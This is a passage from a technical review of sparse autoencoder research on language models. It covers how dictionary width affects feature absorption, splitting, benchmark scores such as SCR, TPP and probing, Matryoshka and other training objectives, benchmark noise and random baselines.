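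Real concepts are unlikely to split this evenly. If 10 of the 40 latents carried 90% of the information, removing 20 would be nearly as effective as removing one latent from the narrow SAE. SCR also measures a classifier's accuracy, which may not rise in proportion to the information removed. Splitting is a plausible explanation, but no published study seems to have tested it directly by measuring ablation sparsity and SCR in the same SAEs. Gao and colleagues measured ablation sparsity in TopK SAEs on GPT-2, while the SCR results come mostly from other architectures on Gemma-2-2B.

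Narrow latents can help researchers remove one subject and leave the rest intact. In SAEBench's unlearning test, researchers try to make a model forget dangerous biology. They first discard latents that fire on more than 0.1% or 1% of ordinary Wikipedia text. From the rest, they choose the 10 or 20 that fire most often on biology text and set them to a large negative value whenever they fire. The test measures how far accuracy on biology questions falls, counting only settings that preserve at least 99% accuracy on other subjects.

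The unlearning score rose with width in all four of the BatchTopK and JumpReLU comparisons above, in one case from 0.019 to 0.308. A wider SAE probably has more latents specific enough to pass the Wikipedia filter. Because the test pushes latents to negative values, a few of them can also have a large effect even if they cover only part of the subject. However, the ReLU SAEs did not clearly improve, and Ghosh and colleagues found that unlearning was the measure most sensitive to the details of each SAE.

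### When probing and ablation disagree

Removing a latent that predicts a concept well may have little effect on the model's output. In an example from Guo, Li and Chen (2026), *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" with a probability of 0.349. Guo and colleagues ranked latents by how their activity statistically relates to the model's answers. Setting the top latent to zero barely changed the probability. Removing the latent ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although this altered the activation only a quarter as much. They chose this example after seeing their overall results, so it does not show how common the problem is.

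In their larger comparison, which covers four pairs of models and SAEs, they used linear probes to predict whether removing a latent would raise or lower the model's score for the correct answer. Among ablations that had any effect, the probes predicted the direction correctly in only 17% to 35% of cases. Predictions from the model's gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the activation, were correct in 91% to 97%. Some of the probes' errors arose because the probes were applied only to the last token of the prompt, while many latents fired only on earlier tokens. For those latents a probe predicts no change, which counts as an error, so accuracy below 50% does not mean that probes usually predict the opposite of what happens.

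The two methods can also disagree when a probe has access to the right token. Guo and colleagues give an example in which an activation contains two numbers that are always equal, and the model uses only the second. A probe on the first number predicts the output perfectly, but changing that number alone does not affect the output. They point out that splitting and absorption can similarly spread a concept over latents with related activity. In a wide SAE, the best latent for a probe might therefore be a poor choice for ablation.

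The study did not vary width, so it cannot show whether such disagreements become more common in larger dictionaries. It found that sets of latents chosen by gradient had larger effects on new prompts than sets chosen by correlation or by the size of their probe weights. So when an ablation has little effect on a model, the SAE may still contain better latents that the researchers did not pick.

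## Matryoshka training and width

An ordinary SAE's loss measures reconstruction only for the whole dictionary, so a general latent can stop firing without raising the loss if more specific latents make up for it. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the loss so that the general latents also have to reconstruct the input without the specific ones. They hoped this would let researchers widen a dictionary without damaging its general latents. The usual alternative is to train SAEs of several widths and evaluate each one, which takes a lot of compute.

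### The nested loss

A Matryoshka SAE keeps its latents in a fixed order and divides them into nested groups, like Russian dolls. Each group, or prefix, starts at the first latent. If the prefix sizes are n₁ < n₂ < … < n_r, where n_r is the full width n, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{j=1}^{r} \|x - \hat{x}_j\|_2^2, \qquad \hat{x}_j = b + \sum_{i=1}^{n_j} z_i d_i$$

Here z_i is the value of latent i, d_i is its decoder direction and b is the decoder's offset. The encoder runs once, so every prefix uses the same latent values. With a single prefix, the formula reduces to the ordinary reconstruction error. Training also includes a small extra term that keeps latents from dying.

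Suppose an SAE has 16,384 latents, with prefixes made up of the first 1,024, the first 4,096 and all 16,384. The model represents the token "Paris" as the sum of three perpendicular unit vectors, one each for places, cities and Paris. The place latent is in all three prefixes, the city latent is in the larger two, and the Paris latent is only in the full dictionary. The table compares three ways to represent this token, all of which are exact when the full dictionary is available.

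| Latents that fire | Error, first 1,024 | Error, first 4,096 | Error, all 16,384 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place, city and Paris | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Place and Paris (Paris has absorbed city) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Paris only (it has absorbed both) | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |

An ordinary SAE's loss includes only the reconstruction error with all 16,384 latents. That error is zero in every row, so the sparsity constraint favours the last row, which needs only one active latent. The nested loss is lowest in the first row, where the general latents keep firing. Adding a fourth, larger prefix would not change this, because the errors of the smaller prefixes do not depend on the new latents.

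Despite this protection, absorption can still lower the total loss if the active latents it frees reduce the error elsewhere by more than absorption adds here. The nested loss also doesn't prevent absorption between two latents that enter at the same prefix. If the city and Paris latents both belonged only to the full dictionary, the first two rows would have the same total.

Bussmann and colleagues saw the expected difference in a small language model trained on children's stories. In an ordinary SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on female words, including "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had specific latents for "Lily" and "Sue", and its general latent for female words still fired on both names.

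### Scores as the dictionary grows

For their main tests, Bussmann and colleagues trained Matryoshka SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with the same data and settings as the other SAEs in SAEBench. These had 65,536 latents and five prefixes, the smallest with 2,048. The Matryoshka SAEs choose their active latents by the BatchTopK rule, which keeps the largest values across a whole batch of tokens, so an ordinary BatchTopK SAE is the closest comparison. At an L0 of 40, the results were:

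| | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |
| First-letter absorption | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Main latents per letter | 1 | 3 |

The Matryoshka SAE had about a tenth of the absorption but slightly worse reconstruction. At higher L0, the language model predicted text about equally well from either reconstruction. The Matryoshka SAE took about 50% longer to train.

In SAEBench, Matryoshka SAEs largely avoided two of the bad trends. Their absorption worsened only slightly with width, and their SCR generally improved. At 65k latents and an L0 between 40 and 200, they also had the best scores of any architecture tested on absorption, SCR, TPP, RAVEL and sparse probing. Above an L0 of 200, they often had no advantage.

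The SCR result is less certain than the absorption result. Karvonen and colleagues found no SCR advantage for Matryoshka SAEs on Pythia-160M. This small model may represent the tested concepts too weakly, or the advantage may depend on the model in some other way. Even on Gemma-2-2B, SCR fell as width increased in the Matryoshka SAEs that Ghosh and colleagues trained.

Composition also seems to grow less with width in Matryoshka SAEs. Bussmann and colleagues trained meta-SAEs, which break decoder directions into shared parts, on dictionaries with 2,304 to 36,864 latents. The directions in ordinary BatchTopK SAEs had more in common as width grew, while those in Matryoshka SAEs had about the same amount in common at every width. At 36,864 latents, the meta-SAEs explained 55% of the variance in the BatchTopK directions and 42% in the Matryoshka ones.

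The largest of these Matryoshka SAEs had an L0 of 32. On average, 22 of the latents active on each token came from the first 2,304, and only about 3 came from the last 18,432, which make up half the dictionary. Most of the extra width therefore went to latents that fire rarely.

Widening a Matryoshka SAE can also enlarge its inner prefixes. In the standard design, the smallest prefix is 1/32 of the dictionary, so it would grow from 128 latents in a 4k SAE to 2,048 in a 65k one. Some of the improvement with width could come from this larger prefix, but no published study seems to have widened a Matryoshka SAE while keeping its inner prefixes fixed.

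### Hedging in the inner prefixes

In the Paris example, the smallest prefix has no latent for cities or Paris, so its error is 2 even when the place latent fires correctly. Tilting the place latent's direction towards the city and Paris features would reduce this error. Chanin and colleagues point out that each inner prefix is effectively a narrow SAE and so prone to hedging. The smallest prefix of the 65k Matryoshka SAEs is well within the range of widths where they had measured the most hedging.

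Hedging and absorption have opposite effects on a general latent's encoder. Hedging adds some of the child feature's direction, and absorption subtracts some of it. Chanin and colleagues therefore tried to balance them by giving each prefix's error a weight:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{j=1}^{r} \beta_j \, \|x - \hat{x}_j\|_2^2$$

If every weight is 1, this is the standard Matryoshka loss. If every weight except the last is 0, it is the ordinary loss.

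Chanin and colleagues first tested this on artificial data with a parent feature, present on 25% of inputs, and three child features, each present on 15% of the parent's inputs. The SAE had four latents, with only the parent's latent in the inner prefix. When the inner prefix had a weight of 0, the parent's latent showed absorption. When they trained that latent on the inner error alone, it showed hedging. At a weight of 0.25, the two effects roughly cancelled and the latents were almost exactly correct. They started training from the correct solution, so the experiment shows that a balanced loss largely preserves that solution but doesn't test whether training would find it from a random start.

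A single weight could not balance children of different frequencies. When the three children occurred on 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's inputs, the best weight was about 0.17, but the parent's latent still showed slight absorption of the rarest child and slight hedging with the most common one. A separate weight for each latent might work better, but the paper leaves this to future work.

Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with 32,768 latents and prefixes of 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768, using ten SAEs at each setting. They set the loss weight of each prefix to a fixed multiple of the next larger prefix's weight. A multiple of about 0.75, which gives weights of 0.32, 0.42, 0.56, 0.75 and 1, did better on TPP, feature splitting and sparse probing than either the ordinary SAE loss or the standard Matryoshka loss, and absorption remained low. SCR was better with higher multiples,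 but they could not fully explain why.

The experiment did not measure hedging in these SAEs, so the evidence that reweighting reduces both errors comes mainly from the artificial data. The better probing and TPP scores fit that explanation but could have other causes. The experiment also used only one full width, and the best weights might differ in a larger dictionary.

Bussmann and colleagues tested a stronger reduction in the inner weights, making each proportional to the number of latents its prefix adds. With their usual five prefixes, each weight is about half that of the next larger prefix. The language model's loss improved to about the level of an ordinary BatchTopK SAE, but absorption and SCR were worse than with equal weights. Changing the number of prefixes produced a similar trade-off. With three prefixes instead of five, the model's loss was lower but absorption was higher.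 With ten, absorption fell slightly, but the model's loss and the automated interpretability score were much worse.

### Other objectives against splitting and absorption

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, add a penalty that compares how latents behave across a batch of tokens. For each latent, they find the one with the most similar decoder direction. If Z_a and Z_b list the two latents' values on every token in the batch, and ρ is the cosine similarity of their directions (or zero if it is negative), the pair's penalty is

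$$\rho^2 \left(\|Z_a\|_2 + \|Z_b\|_2\right)$$

Suppose a concept occurs on eight tokens with a strength of 1. If one latent covers all eight, the L2 norm of its activations is √8, or about 2.8. If two latents cover four tokens each, their norms add up to 2 + 2 = 4, so a penalty on these norms is larger when the concept is split. An L1 penalty is the same in both cases, because the activations always add up to 8.

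The same sum of norms discourages absorption. For example, a parent feature might be active on 25 tokens in a batch of 100, and its child on 5 of those 25. All decoder directions have length one.

| | Sum of values (L1) | Sum of norms |
|---|---|---|
| No absorption | 30 | 7.2 |
| Full absorption | 27.1 | 7.6 |

The L1 penalty favours absorption, while the sum of norms favours separate latents. The factor ρ² strengthens this second effect, because it is zero when the two directions are perpendicular and 0.5 under full absorption. Jin and colleagues prove that their penalty discourages absorption under a certain condition, which held for 88.1% of the absorbing pairs they checked in real SAEs.

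They compared the method with Matryoshka SAEs and with OrtSAE, which directly penalises similar decoder directions. All the SAEs had 65,536 latents and an L0 of 100 on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The figures are averages over five training runs. The last column measures how well the reconstruction preserves the language model's predictions, where 1 is perfect.

| Training method | Absorption | Average similarity to nearest latent | Predictions preserved |
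|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 | 0.333 | 0.9621 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 0.187 | 0.9597 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 0.104 | 0.9615 |
| C²R | 0.066 | 0.099 | 0.9628 |

C²R removed about two thirds of the absorption in BatchTopK SAEs with no loss of accuracy, while Matryoshka training removed about four fifths with a small loss. The difference in absorption between C²R and OrtSAE is smaller than the variation between runs. Jin and colleagues did not compare widths, so their results show that the training objective affects absorption in a wide dictionary, but not whether C²R slows the growth of absorption as width increases.

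In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) did test several widths. They assign each specific latent to a more general parent and allow it to fire only when the parent fires, so a child can't completely suppress its assigned parent. They also use a nested reconstruction loss like that of a Matryoshka SAE, because the firing rule alone does not guarantee a sensible hierarchy. For example, in one of their SAEs, a latent for words about time, such as "today" and "morning", also fired weakly whenever a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" did, so the political latent would count as its child under the firing rule.

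On GPT-2 small, Tree SAEs with about 6,000 latents had less absorption, splitting and composition than Matryoshka SAEs of the same size. At about 49,000 latents, the two designs performed about equally. Cao and colleagues raised L0 in proportion to width, and a higher L0 reduces absorption by itself. The two designs can therefore still be compared at each size, but differences between sizes cannot be attributed to width alone. Tree SAEs also had more dead latents than other designs, which reduces their effective width.

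### Trends that outlast a new objective

Bussmann and colleagues conclude that the problems of wide SAEs come from short-sighted training objectives and are not fundamental. The evidence on absorption supports them, since changing the loss cut absorption by about 90% at the same width and L0, and nearly stopped it from growing as width increased from 4k to 65k latents. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* makes the related point that the ordinary objective can favour splitting even when the underlying features have no finer levels of detail. The decline in SCR probably also depends on the objective, although the conflicting results for Matryoshka SAEs make this less certain.

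Sensitivity, the share of similar new texts on which a latent fires, still declined with width in the Matryoshka SAEs that Tian and colleagues tested at an L0 near 80. The nested loss may protect too few latents to prevent this, since 34,816 latents (53%) in the 65k design belong to no prefix smaller than the full dictionary. Absorption scores cover a few general latents for letters, which are likely to be in an early prefix, while average sensitivity covers every latent that fires often enough to test. Measuring sensitivity separately for each prefix would test this explanation.

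Matryoshka training also leaves some faults in general latents, such as the soft absorption that Grandien and colleagues found in SAEs trained on images. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the nested loss does not guarantee that the same useful features will reappear across training runs or sparsity levels. Hedging may even worsen, because the inner prefixes bring back the shortage of latents that a wider dictionary would otherwise relieve.

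## Noise and confounds in width comparisons

Most of these width trends rest on a few SAEs at each width, and many studies scored each SAE only once. A difference between widths could therefore come from randomness in the test or in training, or from something else that changed with the width. David Chanin's May 2026 audit of SAEBench, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, covers six of its quality measures: both versions of sparse probing, automated interpretability, SCR, TPP and RAVEL. Chanin repeated each test on an unchanged SAE, tracked the scores of new SAEs as they trained, and compared scores with known features in artificial data.

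### Repeating a test on the same SAE

Chanin ran every measure five times on a Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 latents, changing only the random seed, which affects choices such as which latents a test samples. If s is the standard deviation of the five scores, the smallest reliable difference between two SAEs scored once each is

$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,\,4}\; s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

Two equally good SAEs would differ by more than this only 5% of the time. The multiplier t is 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of s.

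Chanin also scored a 16,000-latent SAE from the same layer, so the differences between these two widths can be set against the thresholds.

| Measure | 16k | 65k | Change | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.756 | 0.722 | −0.034 | 0.035 |
| sae-probes, one latent | 0.763 | 0.763 | 0 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.820 | 0.839 | +0.019 | 0.016 |
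| RAVEL | 0.696 | 0.706 | +0.010 | 0.004 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.287 | 0.174 | −0.113 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.138 | 0.094 | −0.044 | 0.083 |

The fall in SCR is more than three times its threshold. The gains in automated interpretability and RAVEL also exceed theirs, but the fall in one-latent sparse probing is just below its threshold and the fall in TPP is only about half its threshold. These thresholds are for single runs, but each score in the table is an average of five. With five runs per SAE, the audit's formula gives a threshold of about 1.46s (the figure in the audit is 1.0s, which doesn't match the formula). By that standard, the falls in sparse probing and TPP are real differences between these two SAEs.

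Score differences that persist when a test is repeated may still not come from width, because repeating a test does not show how much the score would change if the SAE were retrained. To measure this, Chanin trained four slightly different Matryoshka designs from three seeds each. For one-latent sparse probing, the training seed accounted for 71% of the variance in scores and the design for only 5%. For SCR with 10 latents removed, the figures were 45% and 9%. The designs were similar, so their small shares are unsurprising, but for nine of the 34 scores in this comparison, a different design scored best with each seed.

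The same problem appears in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), where the one-latent probing score of a BatchTopK SAE had a standard deviation of 0.026 over three seeds. That is about three times the 0.009 from repeating the test on the 65k Gemma Scope SAE. With that much variation, the scores of two single runs would have to differ by at least 0.07, twice the gap between the two Gemma Scope SAEs, for the difference to stand out from seed noise.

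In the four comparisons from Ghosh and colleagues, with 20 latents removed, SCR always fell by well over the threshold of roughly 0.03 to 0.04 calculated from the audit's standard deviations. TPP also fell in all four, but each fall was smaller than its threshold of at least 0.06, and four changes would all go in the same direction by chance one time in eight.

### Scores that fall during training

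A score difference can exceed the noise and still be a poor indicator of quality. For the second part of the audit, Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each, saving 28 snapshots of each SAE. Probing and automated interpretability scores rose during training, but TPP and SCR with 50 or more latents removed fell in all four SAEs. SCR with 10 latents removed also fell in both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens.

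Chanin concludes that researchers should stop using both tests, because a measure of quality should not get worse as an SAE trains. This assumes that training improves the latents, which is questionable. Training lowers reconstruction error, but if it does so partly by splitting general latents, scores should fall on a sound test of whether a few latents contain a concept.

The comparison with known features is stronger evidence against SCR. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on *SynthSAEBench*, the artificial data with 16,384 known features, and ranked them by how closely their decoder directions matched the true feature directions. This table gives the rank correlation between that measure and each score, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse order.

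| Latents used or removed | Sparse probing | SCR | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | | |
| 10 | | 0.65 | −0.03 |
| 100 | | −0.15 | 0.46 |
| 500 | | −0.64 | 0.60 |

Chanin also built a perfect SAE, whose latents copied the first 4,096 features exactly. With 10 latents removed, it had a lower SCR score than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. One likely reason is that when an SAE has exactly one latent per feature, removing a concept takes only one or two latents, so the other eight or nine removed are unrelated to it. That would explain why the correlation turns negative as more latents are removed, and it could also distort comparisons between widths. 500 latents are 12% of a 4,096-latent dictionary but less than 1% of a 65,536-latent one, so removing that many probably does more unrelated damage to the narrower SAE.

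SCR with 10 latents removed seems more trustworthy, but its correlation with the true features ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 as Chanin varied the artificial data, using five trained SAEs for each version. The decline in SCR with width is well above the noise, but this inconsistent correlation makes its meaning doubtful.

Automated interpretability and RAVEL need real text, so Chanin could not check them against known features. The audit leaves out absorption because it measures a specific fault rather than overall quality. It therefore gives no noise threshold for absorption, the most consistent harm from width, although the increase Zhang and colleagues found, from 4% to 41% of tokens, is unlikely to be scoring noise. All the artificial SAEs had 4,096 latents, so the correlations show only how well a score ranks SAEs of one width. A score that passes the audit could still favour wide or narrow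 dictionaries.

### Equal tokens, unequal training

Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs of every width in SAEBench on 500 million tokens. But Gao and colleagues found that, for GPT-2 small, the number of tokens needed grows as width to the power 0.6, which implies that a 65k SAE needs about 5.3 times as many tokens as a 4k one. The exponent they found for GPT-4, 0.65, implies about 6.1 times as many.

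Increasing the number of training tokens with width by this rule would still give each latent in a wider SAE less training. At an L0 of 80, the average latent fires about 9.8 million times in 500 million tokens in a 4,096-latent SAE, but about 610,000 times in a 65,536-latent SAE. Training the wider SAE on 5.3 times as many tokens raises its average to 3.2 million, still only a third of the narrower SAE's. Gao and colleagues point out that the rule must break down at some width, because the amount of training per latent would otherwise approach zero.

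The shortfall in SAEBench may be smaller than these ratios suggest. Karvonen and colleagues scored 16k TopK and ReLU SAEs during training and found that, on many measures, most of the improvement came in the first 50 million tokens. If the same rule applies to those measures, a 65k SAE would reach that stage at about 115 million tokens, well within its budget. But they caution that larger dictionaries may benefit from more training, since a small change in a score can correspond to a large change in what the latents represent.

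The gap in SCR widened during training in Ghosh and colleagues' SAEs, so more data would probably not close it. Scores that usually rise during training, such as probing scores, are more likely to understate what a wide dictionary can do.

### Matching the number of active latents

SAEBench averages its scaling results over a range of L0, but SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty do not always reach their target L0, so the averages for two widths can cover different L0 values. TPP is so sensitive to L0 that even a moderate mismatch could hide or reverse its trend with width.

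Researchers can remove the mismatch. For *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso wrote a controller that adjusts the penalty during training until the SAE reaches its target L0. TopK and BatchTopK SAEs don't need a controller.

It is less clear that SAEs of different widths should have the same L0. A wider dictionary has latents for more of the model's features, so more of them should be active on a typical token. Suppose an average token has 30 of the features that a narrow SAE covers and 60 of those that a wide one covers. An L0 of 40 is then too high for the narrow SAE and too low for the wide one, and too low an L0 makes absorption and mixed latents more likely. These faults would look like effects of width, although a higher L0 might reduce them. Comparing whole curves of score against L0 avoids choosing a single value, and Karvonen and colleagues recommend something similar for comparing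 SAE designs.

### Dead and rare latents

If most latents in a wide dictionary are dead, its scores are effectively those of a narrower, badly trained dictionary. To keep latents alive, Gao and colleagues initialized each latent's encoder direction as a copy of its decoder direction and added a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones miss. Studies that use different methods to prevent dead latents will have different effective widths even when n, the total number of latents, is the same.

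Dead latents can also affect comparisons across L0 values. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained Matryoshka SAEs in which many latents died at an L0 of 15, and the SAEs' quality scores dropped. Adapting the extra loss term to the nested dictionaries kept more latents alive and raised the scores, most of all at low L0. The drop was therefore at least partly a training problem, though it had looked like a weakness of the Matryoshka design.

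Definitions of "dead" vary as well. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not fired in 10 million tokens, while Korznikov and colleagues use a firing rate below one in a million. A latent that fires once every two million tokens is dead by the second definition but almost certainly alive by the first, since it should fire about five times in 10 million tokens. The choice of definition affects wide dictionaries most because they have more latents this rare. Some of the dead latents in *SynthSAEBench* did fire occasionally, but less often than the cut-off required.

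Filtering out rare latents causes a similar problem. Tian and colleagues' sensitivity test excluded a larger share of the latents in wider Gemma Scope SAEs, but the number that passed still rose from about 32,000 at a width of 65k to 220,000 at a width of one million. The wider SAE could contain a larger number of sensitive latents, even though its average sensitivity was lower. Part of the filtering comes from using 2 million tokens of text at every width. Using 16 times as much text for a dictionary 16 times as wide would give the average latent the same number of chances to fire.

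### Random baselines

Even a reliable rise in a score may not mean that the latents are closer to the model's features if an SAE that has learned almost no features can score nearly as well. Korznikov and colleagues tested this with three baselines, each of which keeps part of an SAE at or near random values and trains the rest as usual. The first fixes the decoder directions. The second lets them move but keeps each one's cosine similarity to its random starting direction at 0.8 or more. The third fixes the encoder directions, so training can change only the threshold at which each latent fires and what it adds to the reconstruction.

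These are their results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Random decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Decoder near its random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

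On each quality measure, at least one baseline comes close to trained SAEs, but no baseline comes close on all of them, so Korznikov and colleagues' claim that the baselines match trained SAEs is only partly true. Across two models, three layers and two architectures, trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on variance explained, 21 of 30 on one-latent probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL.

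In the baseline that stays near its random start, each latent can still learn a substantial part of a real feature. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of up to 0.6 to a direction perpendicular to that starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum similarity from 0.8 to 0.95, which lowers the 0.6 to 0.31, one-latent probing fell slightly, from 0.659 to 0.637, and RAVEL from 0.728 to 0.681. Those scores are harder to explain by what the decoder learned, although the encoder was still free to learn.

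For probing, the random encoder is the strictest test because the score depends only on when latents fire. It scores 0.638, about the same as the 0.65 that SAEBench reports for the best single number in the raw activation at this layer. A trained SAE scores 0.72, so its advantage on this measure is about 0.07, rather than the 0.22 obtained by comparing it with 0.50.

Korznikov and colleagues suggest that dictionary size alone can inflate probing scores, since some of the tens of thousands of latents will match a concept by chance. A rough calculation suggests that width has only a small effect on these chance matches. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, the best of 4,096 random directions has a cosine similarity of about 0.075 with a given direction, and the best of 65,536 has about 0.089. Probing scores stayed roughly flat as width increased in SAEBench and Gemma Scope, so if chance matches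 do help wider dictionaries, they may be offsetting a slight decline.

The baselines are a bigger problem for automated interpretability, which rises with width. In Korznikov and colleagues' test, the fully trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.90, and the one whose decoder was kept near its random start scored 0.88. That difference is about the same size as the gain from 16k to 65k latents in Chanin's audit, though the two tests use different mixes of text. A gain of 0.02 from width can therefore be repeatable and still be no larger than the effect of heavily restricting the decoder. The random encoder did much worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7, so the measure does detect when latents fire on arbitrary text.

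Korznikov and colleagues used only one width per model (73,728 latents for Gemma-2-2B), so it is unknown whether the baselines' scores also rise with width. If they rise as fast as trained SAEs' scores, the trend is not evidence about learned features.

### A comparison that would isolate width

No published study appears to control for all of these factors. Researchers could do so by training SAEs of a single architecture at seven widths, doubling from 1,024 to 65,536 latents. Each width would need several values of L0, at least three training seeds, and two training budgets, one with the same number of tokens at every width and one that grows as the number of latents to the power 0.6. With four values of L0 and three seeds, that makes 168 SAEs, fewer than the 200 or more in SAEBench. Researchers would also report the number of live latents, increase the test text in proportion to width,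 and train random baselines at every width. If absorption still increased with width under the growing budget, across the whole range of L0 and by more than the variation between seeds, width itself would be the likely cause.

Seven widths would also allow a search for a peak. If width had no effect on a score, the middle of three widths would still score best a third of the time. SAEBench has eight measures and seven architectures, so about 19 of the 56 combinations would show a peak by chance. Adding widths alone does not solve this, because with seven the best score would fall between the two ends 71% of the time. To be evidence of an effect, a peak has to exceed the scores at both ends by more than the variation between training seeds.

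*SynthSAEBench* would be a good place to start a width sweep. Training one of its 4,096-latent SAEs takes 15 to 20 minutes on a single H100 graphics processor, and wider ones would take longer. The data has 16,384 features, so the sweep would run from SAEs with far fewer latents than features, where hedging should be worst, to SAEs with four latents per feature, where splitting and composition have the most room to occur. Linear probes trained on the artificial activations detect the 4,096 most common features with an average F1 of 0.97, while the latents of the best SAE reach about 0.88, so greater width could help.

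The sweep would have to measure feature recovery directly, because SAEs that explain the same share of the variance can recover very different shares of the features. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs of four architectures on simpler artificial data with 3,200 features, and each SAE explained about 71% of the variance. The TopK SAE recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, mostly the common ones.

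A width comparison would also need a score that does not depend on dictionary size. The usual score pairs each latent with a different true feature and averages the similarity across pairs. An SAE with 1,024 latents that learns 1,024 features perfectly scores 1. An SAE with 8,192 latents that learns 6,000 features perfectly, and whose other latents match their features with a similarity of 0.3, scores 0.81, although it has learned almost six times as many features perfectly.
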